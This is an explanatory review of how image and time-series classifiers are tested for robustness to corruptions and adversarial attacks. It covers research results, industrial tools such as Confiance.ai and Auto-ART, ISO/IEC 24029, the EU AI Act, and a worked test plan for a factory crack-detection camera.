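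Accuracy under attack is often much higher than certified accuracy, but the two may not be directly comparable. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found gaps of up to 30 points and attributed them to conservative statistical estimates from only 200 samples. However, it measured accuracy under attack only on inputs the model had originally classified correctly, whereas certified accuracy counted every input. If a model is right on 80% of inputs and an attack changes none of those correct answers, it scores 100% on the first measure but at most 80% on the second. The attacks were also made for a different model, so stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

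### Smoothing for time-series classifiers

Smoothing works the same way on sensor recordings, but a network whose predictions vary a lot under noise gets a small certified radius. Averaging several networks makes the predictions steadier, but each one must be trained. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, get a similar effect from one network. During training, they hide a random tenth of the readings. To certify a recording, they make 1,000 noisy copies, apply the same five masks to each and average the network's outputs over the masks. Each copy then counts as one vote. The masks must stay fixed because the proof requires the same classifier for every input.

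The experiments covered three network designs on six datasets. The table gives the average certified radius and the accuracy for a convolutional network with σ = 0.4.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | Self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) |

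On the chlorine data, the self-ensemble more than doubled the radius of a single network with little loss of accuracy, and it took about a fifth as long to train as five networks. On SyntheticControl, both radius and accuracy fell. The method also tended to reduce the accuracy of a design with a recurrent part, which Dong and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to missing readings.

A large average radius can be misleading. With σ = 1.6 on the chlorine data, radii rose to between 2.9 and 3.8, but accuracy was 54% to 55% for every method and design. The networks were probably giving almost every recording the same label, which would make their answers very hard to change.

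Dong and colleagues also attacked the convolutional classifiers with PGD. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 on the chlorine data, the attack succeeded 98% of the time without smoothing, 55% with ordinary smoothing and 24% with the self-ensemble. On CricketX at a budget of 1, it succeeded about equally often against ordinary smoothing (32%) and the self-ensemble (33%). These certificates offer little protection against delays. On standardized data, delaying a pulse one standard deviation high by one step produces a change of ℓ2 size 1.4, larger than any average radius in the table.

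## Whether corruption results predict adversarial results

Adding noise to a set of photographs takes little computation, while a strong attack can take thousands of passes through the network for every image. If accuracy under noise predicted accuracy under attack, testers could avoid most of that computation. Two papers from 2019 disagreed about whether the two are related. One argued that both kinds of failure occur because the images a model misclassifies lie close to ordinary ones. The other argued that robustness to corruptions and to attacks are independent and need separate tests.

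### The case for a shared cause

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) treats all the inputs a model gets wrong as one region, the error set. An attack looks for the point in this region nearest to a clean image, while a noise test measures how often random changes to the image land in the region. For a linear classifier, which has a flat decision boundary, the distance to the nearest error determines the error rate in noise, and vice versa.

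This is because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in that direction by a random amount, also with standard deviation σ. If μ is the error rate under noise, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. The decision boundary is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√3,072, or about 5.5, from the clean image. So even though the classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies right, a well-chosen change about 24 times smaller than the typical noise is enough to reach the boundary.

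Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues used PGD to look for the nearest errors and compared their distances with the formula's predictions. The two were close for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images they tested. For example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, an attack found an error at only 0.024, so the distance predicted from the error rate for one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest mistake.

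A theorem guarantees that, whatever the shape of the decision boundary, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, provided μ is below one half. It does not guarantee the same for the clean image.

Training results also supported a link between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training with Gaussian noise raised it to 81.2%. Noise training also made the network moderately more robust to adversarial attacks.

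### The case for separate properties

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad classes, such as dogs and insects. They trained one copy on images altered with ten common types of change, including noise, blur and rotation, and others on adversarial images. The table gives the ratio of accuracy on altered images to accuracy on clean images for three of the networks.

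| Test | Standard | Trained on common changes | Trained on PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| FGSM attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of ten common changes | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

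Training on common corruptions gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks, and adversarial training left the average for common corruptions at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. But adversarial training helped a lot with noise and blur and did harm with contrast, brightness and position, and these effects cancelled out in the average. The relationship is positive for some corruptions and negative for others, so calling the two independent is too strong.

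The size of the attacks may explain why the network trained on common changes did so badly against them, even though those changes included Gaussian noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020), noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 18.1% to 28.1%, but the attack's budget was 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. Laugros and colleagues used budgets from 0.005 to 0.05 on the same scale. Noise training may move the decision boundary far enough to stop very small attacks but not these larger ones.

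Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found evidence for both positions in an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, a network's ordinary mistakes were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while its adversarial mistakes were almost everywhere and often obvious. But when the attacker could use only the kind of images the task produces, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

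### Why noise and fog give opposite results

Adversarial training makes networks more robust to noise but often less robust to fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained this with the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as in a gradual shift from light to dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so it adds far more fine detail than a photograph usually has. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

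The researchers compared three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by nine points. That is enough to account for its five-point loss on contrast, but not for the whole 17-point loss on fog. The effect on contrast is uncertain because Ford and colleagues measured a larger fall, from 92% to 77%.

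The choice of score can reverse the overall conclusion. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by about four points, but it also raised the mean corruption error from the ordinary network's baseline of 100% to 108%. Mean corruption error gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well, such as fog.

To test the frequency explanation, Yin and colleagues added single waves of equal ℓ2 size to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made the networks much more robust to high frequencies but slightly less robust to the lowest. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others when random noise was limited to the lowest frequencies. These results suggest that both methods make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog and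 low contrast disturb. They also fit the later finding by Laugros and colleagues that corruptions of fine detail overlap.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because the low ones carry most of the information in a photograph.

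Removing fine detail is not a reliable defence against attacks either. A filter that removed high frequencies raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 77% to 83%. But the ordinary network was also sensitive to many of the frequencies such a filter leaves in place, so an attacker could use those instead. After adversarial training, PGD's changes shifted towards low frequencies.

### Defences that fail on altered digits

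Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST handwritten digits and compared an ordinary network with five published adversarial defences on the corrupted images. Three of the defences were adversarially trained networks. The other two were a capsule network, which organises its neurons in groups, and ABS, which learns what images of each digit look like. The table shows one of the adversarially trained networks.

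| Accuracy | Ordinary | PGD-trained | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 85.5% | 97.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 91.2% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 82.5% |

All the defences had lower average accuracy than the ordinary network, and the adversarially trained networks made more than twice as many errors as it did. Another defence was only 10.4% accurate on brightened digits, about the same as guessing.

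Mu and Gilmer attribute the adversarially trained networks' poor results to a shortcut. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a network can cancel small changes by treating values below about 0.5 as black and values above it as white. This protects against any ℓ∞ attack too small to move a pixel past 0.5. But a large enough increase in brightness makes the network treat the whole background as white, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 does the same to about one black pixel in 20. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 78.2% under such noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

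MNIST-C shows that a model can gain real robustness to small attacks while becoming much less robust to corruptions. The problem is probably less severe for photographs, because a network that reduced every pixel of a photograph to black or white would lose a lot of useful information.

### Adversarial training with small budgets

Much of the disagreement over whether adversarial training helps with corruptions comes from the choice of training budget. Rusak and colleagues found that published, adversarially trained ImageNet models were less accurate on ImageNet-C than ordinary ones, at 29.1% versus 39.2% for ResNet-50 and 35.0% versus 45.0% for ResNet-152. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, so its lower score on corrupted ones may largely reflect a general loss of accuracy.

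Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained models with different adversarial budgets. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training was 74.5% accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%. Choosing the model with the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 could therefore mean choosing one that is almost nine points less accurate on corrupted images than the model trained at 1/255. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) similarly found that accuracy on almost all corruptions fell once the training budget passed 1 or 2, presumably in units of 1/255.

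The smaller budget works better because it lowers clean accuracy less. At 1/255, clean accuracy was still 93.3%. Kireev and colleagues also found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.1 protected against corruptions about ten times that size, although protection against attacks usually doesn't extend far beyond the training budget. Corruptions aren't chosen to be as harmful as possible, so moving the decision boundary slightly farther from the inputs can prevent many random errors.

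The benefit was much smaller on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the best ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Even on CIFAR-10-C, performance on fog and contrast fell.

### Larger models and damage to part of an image

Newer models are larger and trained on more data, which might improve both kinds of robustness. In a study of 36 models, Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the effects of model size and data separately. With model size held fixed, ten times as much data lowered the average failure rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5 points with the amount of data held fixed. These estimates are uncertain because larger models usually had more training data.

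Zimmerli and colleagues call all six of their tests adversarial attacks, but the tests mostly make random or preset changes, such as new colours and geometric masks, and none uses gradients. The results are therefore good evidence about corruptions but provide little evidence about the worst case. A large pretrained model can still be very vulnerable to a gradient-based attack, as ViT-B/16 was in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

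Real damage may also affect only part of an image, as when a car's camera lens has a dirty patch. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of damage for segmentation models, which assign a label to every pixel. Earlier studies of these models had mostly corrupted the whole image.

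For a linear classifier, Ford and colleagues' formula also works within a single region. If noise in one corner causes errors 1% of the time when σ is 0.1, an attacker who can change only that corner needs a change of about 0.23. This result doesn't predict how large a change is needed in the other corners, because the classifier may depend on them more or less heavily. In a segmentation model, damage to one area can also cause mistakes in another, because the model uses the surroundings to classify each pixel. Testers would therefore need to try several locations and count errors inside and outside the damaged area separately.

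### When one result predicts the other

Errors under Gaussian noise are good evidence that small adversarial perturbations exist, especially under the ℓ2 norm, but the absence of errors is much weaker evidence of robustness. A linear classifier can withstand every perturbation of ℓ2 size up to 0.5 only if its error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 is below about one in 3.5 million. A few thousand noisy copies are too few to establish a rate that low, and a neural network with a curved boundary might fail even if it achieved that rate.

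A defence can also improve robustness to corruptions without stopping attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* reports that one adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

Noise tests are more useful as a warning of gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had appeared to work only because of masking, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a new defence for photographs shows a large gain under attack but none under noise, its developers should suspect masking and try stronger attacks. This result would not prove masking, since the MNIST networks became more robust to small attacks while getting worse under noise.

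In the other direction, better results under attack predict better results on noise and some kinds of blur when the models have similar clean accuracy. This works best for small images and small training budgets. On fog, and often on contrast, the more attack-resistant model may well do worse. The norm used in the attack also matters, because models can rank very differently under different norms.

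## Combining the tests in industrial evaluations

Engineers who approve a model usually need several kinds of test and must decide beforehand what counts as a pass. Confiance.ai, a French research programme with government funding and partners such as Renault and Airbus, developed a procedure for this. Awadid and Robert describe the procedure and its supporting software in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*.

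### The Confiance.ai procedure

The procedure starts from a requirement that gives the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation. For example, accuracy may fall by at most 3 points under a blur 2 pixels wide. The engineer then takes four steps:

1. Write down the task, the type of data and the type of perturbation.
2. Choose a tool that can handle all three.
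3. Apply the perturbation to the test set and run the model on it.
4. Compare the result with the model's performance on the unaltered test set.

Suppose the model is 97% accurate on clean images. If it is 95% accurate on the blurred ones, it meets the requirement. If it is 93% accurate, the drop is slightly too large, so the engineer reduces the blur until the drop is within 3 points, perhaps at 1.5 pixels. If it is only 70% accurate, the engineer stops and reports the failure. Awadid and Robert do not say how large a drop should make the engineer stop.

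A model that passes only at 1.5 pixels has still failed the original requirement, and the engineer should report that. The lower figure does show how much blur the model can tolerate. Awadid and Robert also suggest continuing almost to zero strength whatever the result, which gives a full curve of the model's score against strength. This is probably better for corruptions, because the tests take little computation. Even the model that scored 70% might cope with a milder blur, which a factory could guarantee by using a faster shutter.

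The requirement should also include a minimum score, because the program that always answers "cat" would pass any test that measured only the change.

### What the tools take in and report

| Tool | Input | Changes it makes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack characteriser | A neural network and test data | Adversarial attacks of varying strength | A robustness ratio |
| AIMOS | Many types of model | Noise, blur, lost pixels or lines, and changes such as mirroring | How often the output responds as it should |
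| Noise-amplification tool | Images or time series | Blur, dead pixels, random noise | Performance on the noisier data |
| Non-overlapping corruption benchmarker | Images | Simulated corruptions at several severities | The drop in accuracy |
| Time-series characteriser | Time series | Noise, including noise at particular frequencies | A noise sample and a plot of the results |

The attack characteriser uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks and defences that IBM started. Awadid and Robert name PGD, DeepFool and NewtonFool among its attacks. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and NewtonFool lowers the model's confidence in its original answer. All three use gradients, so a model with masked gradients could get a good ratio without being robust. Engineers should therefore add an attack that doesn't need gradients. They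 should also check that ART's version of each attack works well, because its Auto-PGD did much worse than the original code in AttackBench.

The corruption benchmarker's name suggests that it uses the overlapping score from Laugros and colleagues to avoid counting similar corruptions more than once. The noise-amplification tool and the time-series characteriser both apply short Python scripts, so engineers can write new scripts for faults in their own plant.

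AIMOS performs metamorphic testing, which checks whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on the output. For example, if an approaching aircraft is moved from the right to the left, a collision-avoidance system should recommend the mirror image of its original manoeuvre. The tester doesn't need to know the correct manoeuvre, so the method works on unlabelled data. But a model can respond consistently and still be wrong, so AIMOS cannot replace a test of accuracy.

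The programme has two further tools. One, Chiru, applies noise and blur and shows the results in a graphical interface. The other evaluates digital watermarks that prove who owns a model. None of the seven tools supplies newly collected data, so engineers have to arrange tests of natural distribution shift themselves.

### The missing industrial results

Awadid and Robert report that the programme tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection, but the detailed results are confidential. Public numbers therefore don't show whether the procedure finds more failures than ordinary testing would.

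*Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from CEA-List, the French research institute that developed AIMOS, describes two trials of the tool. In one, AIMOS ranked models that inspect photographs of Renault's rear-axle welds by how stable the models remained as image quality fell. In the other, it tested 45 of Airbus's collision-avoidance networks for the symmetry described above. Forty-two were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable. These results show that AIMOS can pick out unusual networks, but they don't measure how often those networks gave dangerous advice.

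Renault's managers had a practical reason to want such tests. According to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, the weld system had already proved feasible, but quality managers were reluctant to use it in stations where a person checked the welds, especially critical ones. CEA-List reports that Renault planned to add AIMOS to its quality control, which is some evidence that the company found it useful. A new European Trustworthy AI Association is to maintain and spread the programme's methods (IRT SystemX, 2025).

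### Proof, attack and improvement

Confiance.ai's main procedure relies on testing because proofs are often impractical. The network may be too large, the verification software may not support its design, or nobody may have written a precise specification. Khedher and colleagues recommend trying a proof anyway, in a pipeline with three stages:

1. Try to prove that no allowed change can alter the model's output.
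2. If a proof is not feasible, attack the model.
3. If an attack succeeds, improve the model with adversarial training or another defence.

It makes sense to apply the first two stages image by image. If verification software proves 600 out of 1,000 images robust, finds harmful changes for 100, and runs out of time on the remaining 300, only those 300 need further attacks.

The pipeline covers only the changes in the stated set. A proof that no pixel change of up to 1/255 matters doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens, so the model also needs corruption tests. Engineers have to repeat these tests after the third stage, because adversarial training can make a model worse in fog or low contrast. The retest should include some new images, since repeatedly adjusting a model to pass the same test can produce one that passes only that test.

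### Auto-ART

Auto-ART is an open-source program that tries to automate much of this work. Talluri, who released it in April 2026, gave it more than 50 attacks and two quick checks to run before them. The first is a score called the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), which measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes:

RDI = (distance between classes − distance within classes) / distance between classes

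The distance between classes is the average distance between their centres, and the distance within classes is the average distance from an image to the centre of its own class. If these distances are 10 and 3, the RDI is 0.7.

Talluri ranked ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by RDI and by AutoAttack. The two rankings were similar, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82, which means that about 91% of pairs were in the same order. The index is therefore promising for a first look at similar models, but it measures only how the features are arranged and does not search for harmful changes to the input. Talluri reports a time saving of about 30-fold, but the paper's timing table shows about 360-fold on the largest network, with 15 seconds for both quick checks and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack.

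The second check looks for gradient masking. Talluri calls it FOSC, but the formula is the average size of the loss gradient, not the measure of unfinished attacks that Li and colleagues used with TRADES. It flagged the two least robust of the ten models, which scored 60.27% and 43.21% under AutoAttack. Talluri doesn't report a stronger attack that lowered either score, so there is no evidence that these models mask their gradients. The check flags only large gradients, so it would miss a model that rounds its inputs, whose gradient is zero. Auto-ART's full version also compares attacks with and without access to the model, which might catch such a case. It detected 92% of 12 known cases of masking, but Talluri chose the gradient threshold using those same cases.

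Auto-ART then attacks each model under several norms. On average over the ten models:

| Score | Difference from ℓ∞ robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over the norms | 12.3 points lower |
| Worst norm | 23.5 points lower |

The worst norm was therefore 11.2 points below the average, although the paper's abstract gives this gap as 23.5 points. The models were usually weakest against ℓ1 attacks, as one would expect after training against ℓ∞ attacks. The gap depends on the budgets, and a larger ℓ1 budget would widen it.

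A model's lowest accuracy against attacks in any single norm can understate the danger from an attacker who may choose a different norm for each image. If ℓ1 attacks break images 1 to 4 out of ten and ℓ2 attacks break images 5 to 7, the lowest accuracy under one norm is 60%, but accuracy falls to 30% when the attacker can use either.

These results support testing several norms, but they come from ten models that all classify CIFAR-10 images. It is still unknown whether Auto-ART's quick checks would work on models that use industrial camera or sensor data.

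### What ISO/IEC 24029 and the AI Act require

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, organised around properties such as stability (the output stays the same) and sensitivity (how far the output moves).

Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the closest to the tests in an ordinary factory. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a draft, although voting had closed. Under the draft text from ISO (2025), developers must:

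- describe where and how the system will operate, and which perturbations it may meet there;
- set thresholds before the assessment and justify them;
- test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations;
- judge each part of the operating range against its own threshold;
- take account of any change in numerical precision when they install the model;
- keep checking the model in use, more often where the risk is higher.

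The draft doesn't specify numerical thresholds, a fixed list of corruptions or a required sample size. Its two-sentence section on measuring adversarial robustness suggests reporting the error rate at a fixed maximum perturbation and names FGSM and PGD as possible attacks, but it doesn't specify the maximum or warn about gradient masking. A developer could use a weak attack, still follow that section, and report a high robustness score.

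The European Union's AI Act has legal force but is even less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the Act counts resistance to accidental errors and faults as robustness, and resistance to deliberate attacks as cybersecurity. What researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls mainly under cybersecurity.

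The Act does not define robustness, "consistent" performance or the system's "lifecycle", and leaves unclear what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness. It also regulates whole systems, while most published tests measure only the model. Nolte and colleagues expect technical standards to supply much of the detail. The non-binding *Robustness guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still in development.

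The delay in preparing standards is one reason why lawmakers postponed the rules. Auto-ART's compliance report assumes that they apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as in education, employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

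The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also exempted AI in machinery from the Act's main requirements. The European Commission must instead add similar requirements to the law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many factory cameras may not count as high-risk. Under the new regulation, a system used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. A camera used to find scratches in paint would normally be exempt, but one used to find cracks in a load-bearing part might not be. Its status would also depend on the law for the product concerned.

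### A plan for a factory camera

Engineers have to supply the numbers that the standards and the law leave out. Suppose a camera above a factory's conveyor belt photographs each metal bracket the factory makes, and a classifier labels it "sound" or "cracked".

In operation, the belt moves at up to 0.5 metres per second. The lamps lose up to 30% of their brightness before staff replace them, and dust may cover up to 2% of the image. The classifier runs on a small processor that uses 8-bit numbers. Hasan and Peng's results on crowd counting suggest that converting a network to 8-bit numbers can change its robustness, so the engineers test the 8-bit version.

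**Corruptions.** The engineers calculate that motion blur is at most 4 pixels long, because a bracket moves 1 millimetre during the 2-millisecond exposure and the camera records 4 pixels per millimetre. They test this blur, 30% dimmer light and 2% dust separately. They then test the blur and dim light together, because the belt keeps moving at the same speed when an old lamp dims. They also collect photographs of real cracks from another production line to test for natural shift.

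**Threat model.** An attacker who controlled the camera's connection could replace the whole photograph with one of a sound bracket. No classifier could then detect the crack, so the factory has to secure the connection. But a dishonest supplier might still paint a small mark on a cracked bracket to fool the classifier. The engineers assume that the supplier knows the model and can paint a square away from the crack, measuring up to 5 by 5 millimetres (400 pixels). AutoAttack is designed for norm limits, so they adapt PGD and a random search to change only that square. They then paint the most harmful marks on real brackets and photograph them.

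**Thresholds.** The classifier may miss at most 3% of cracked brackets under any expected condition, and at most 10% under attack. It may raise a false alarm on at most 5% of sound brackets. The engineers count missed cracks and false alarms separately because missed cracks are more dangerous.

**Sample size.** They use 500 different cracked brackets so that the trials are independent. If the true miss rate were 3%, they would expect 15 misses, and the chance of seeing eight or fewer would be below 5%. They therefore allow at most eight. They accept that a classifier with a true miss rate of 1% would still fail about 7% of the time. For attacks, the same calculation with the 10% limit allows 38 misses.

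If only one bracket in 2,000 is cracked, finding 500 cracked ones would mean checking about a million. The engineers therefore crack most of the test brackets deliberately. Artificial cracks may look different from real ones, so the photographs from the other line are especially valuable. The engineers have only 100 of these, and the classifier must not miss any, because even one miss would make it too plausible that the true miss rate is above 3%.

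**Report.** The engineers list the result of each test separately:

| Test | Cracks missed | Most allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 2 of 500 | 8 | Pass |
| Motion blur | 4 of 500 | 8 | Pass |
| Dim light | 3 of 500 | 8 | Pass |
| Dust | 5 of 500 | 8 | Pass |
| Motion blur and dim light | 24 of 500 | 8 | Fail |
| Real cracks, other production line | 0 of 100 | 0 | Pass |
| Painted mark | 140 of 500 | 38 | Fail |

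A second table gives false alarms under the same conditions. The Industrial AI Robustness Card from Windmann and colleagues suggests also including the versions of the model and data, the intended use, the operating range, curves of performance against severity, and known limitations. The card focuses on realistic faults instead of adversarial attacks, so the engineers have to add the threat model and the attack results.

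Averaging the test results would hide the failure under blur and dim light. Over the first five tests, the classifier misses an average of 7.6 cracks out of 500, or 1.5%, which is half the limit. But with an old lamp and a fast belt it misses 4.8%, and it could continue to for weeks until someone replaces the lamp. Overall accuracy would hide even more, because only one bracket in 2,000 is cracked, so a classifier that missed every crack would be 99.95% accurate.

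Auto-ART's overall security score has a similar weakness. It weights clean accuracy at 40%, resistance to attacks at 40% and certified robustness at 20%. A model can therefore offset a 10-point rise in successful attacks with a 10-point gain in accuracy on clean images.

Separate scores also help the engineers decide what to do. Following Confiance.ai's procedure, they reduce the strength of the blur in the dim-light test that the classifier failed. Suppose the classifier misses seven cracks when the blur is 2.4 pixels long, which corresponds to a belt speed of 0.3 metres per second. The factory could run the belt at that speed whenever the lamps are dim, or replace the lamps sooner. It could also send every bracket with painted marks to a person. If the engineers retrain the classifier instead, they need to repeat all seven tests, including the five that it passed.
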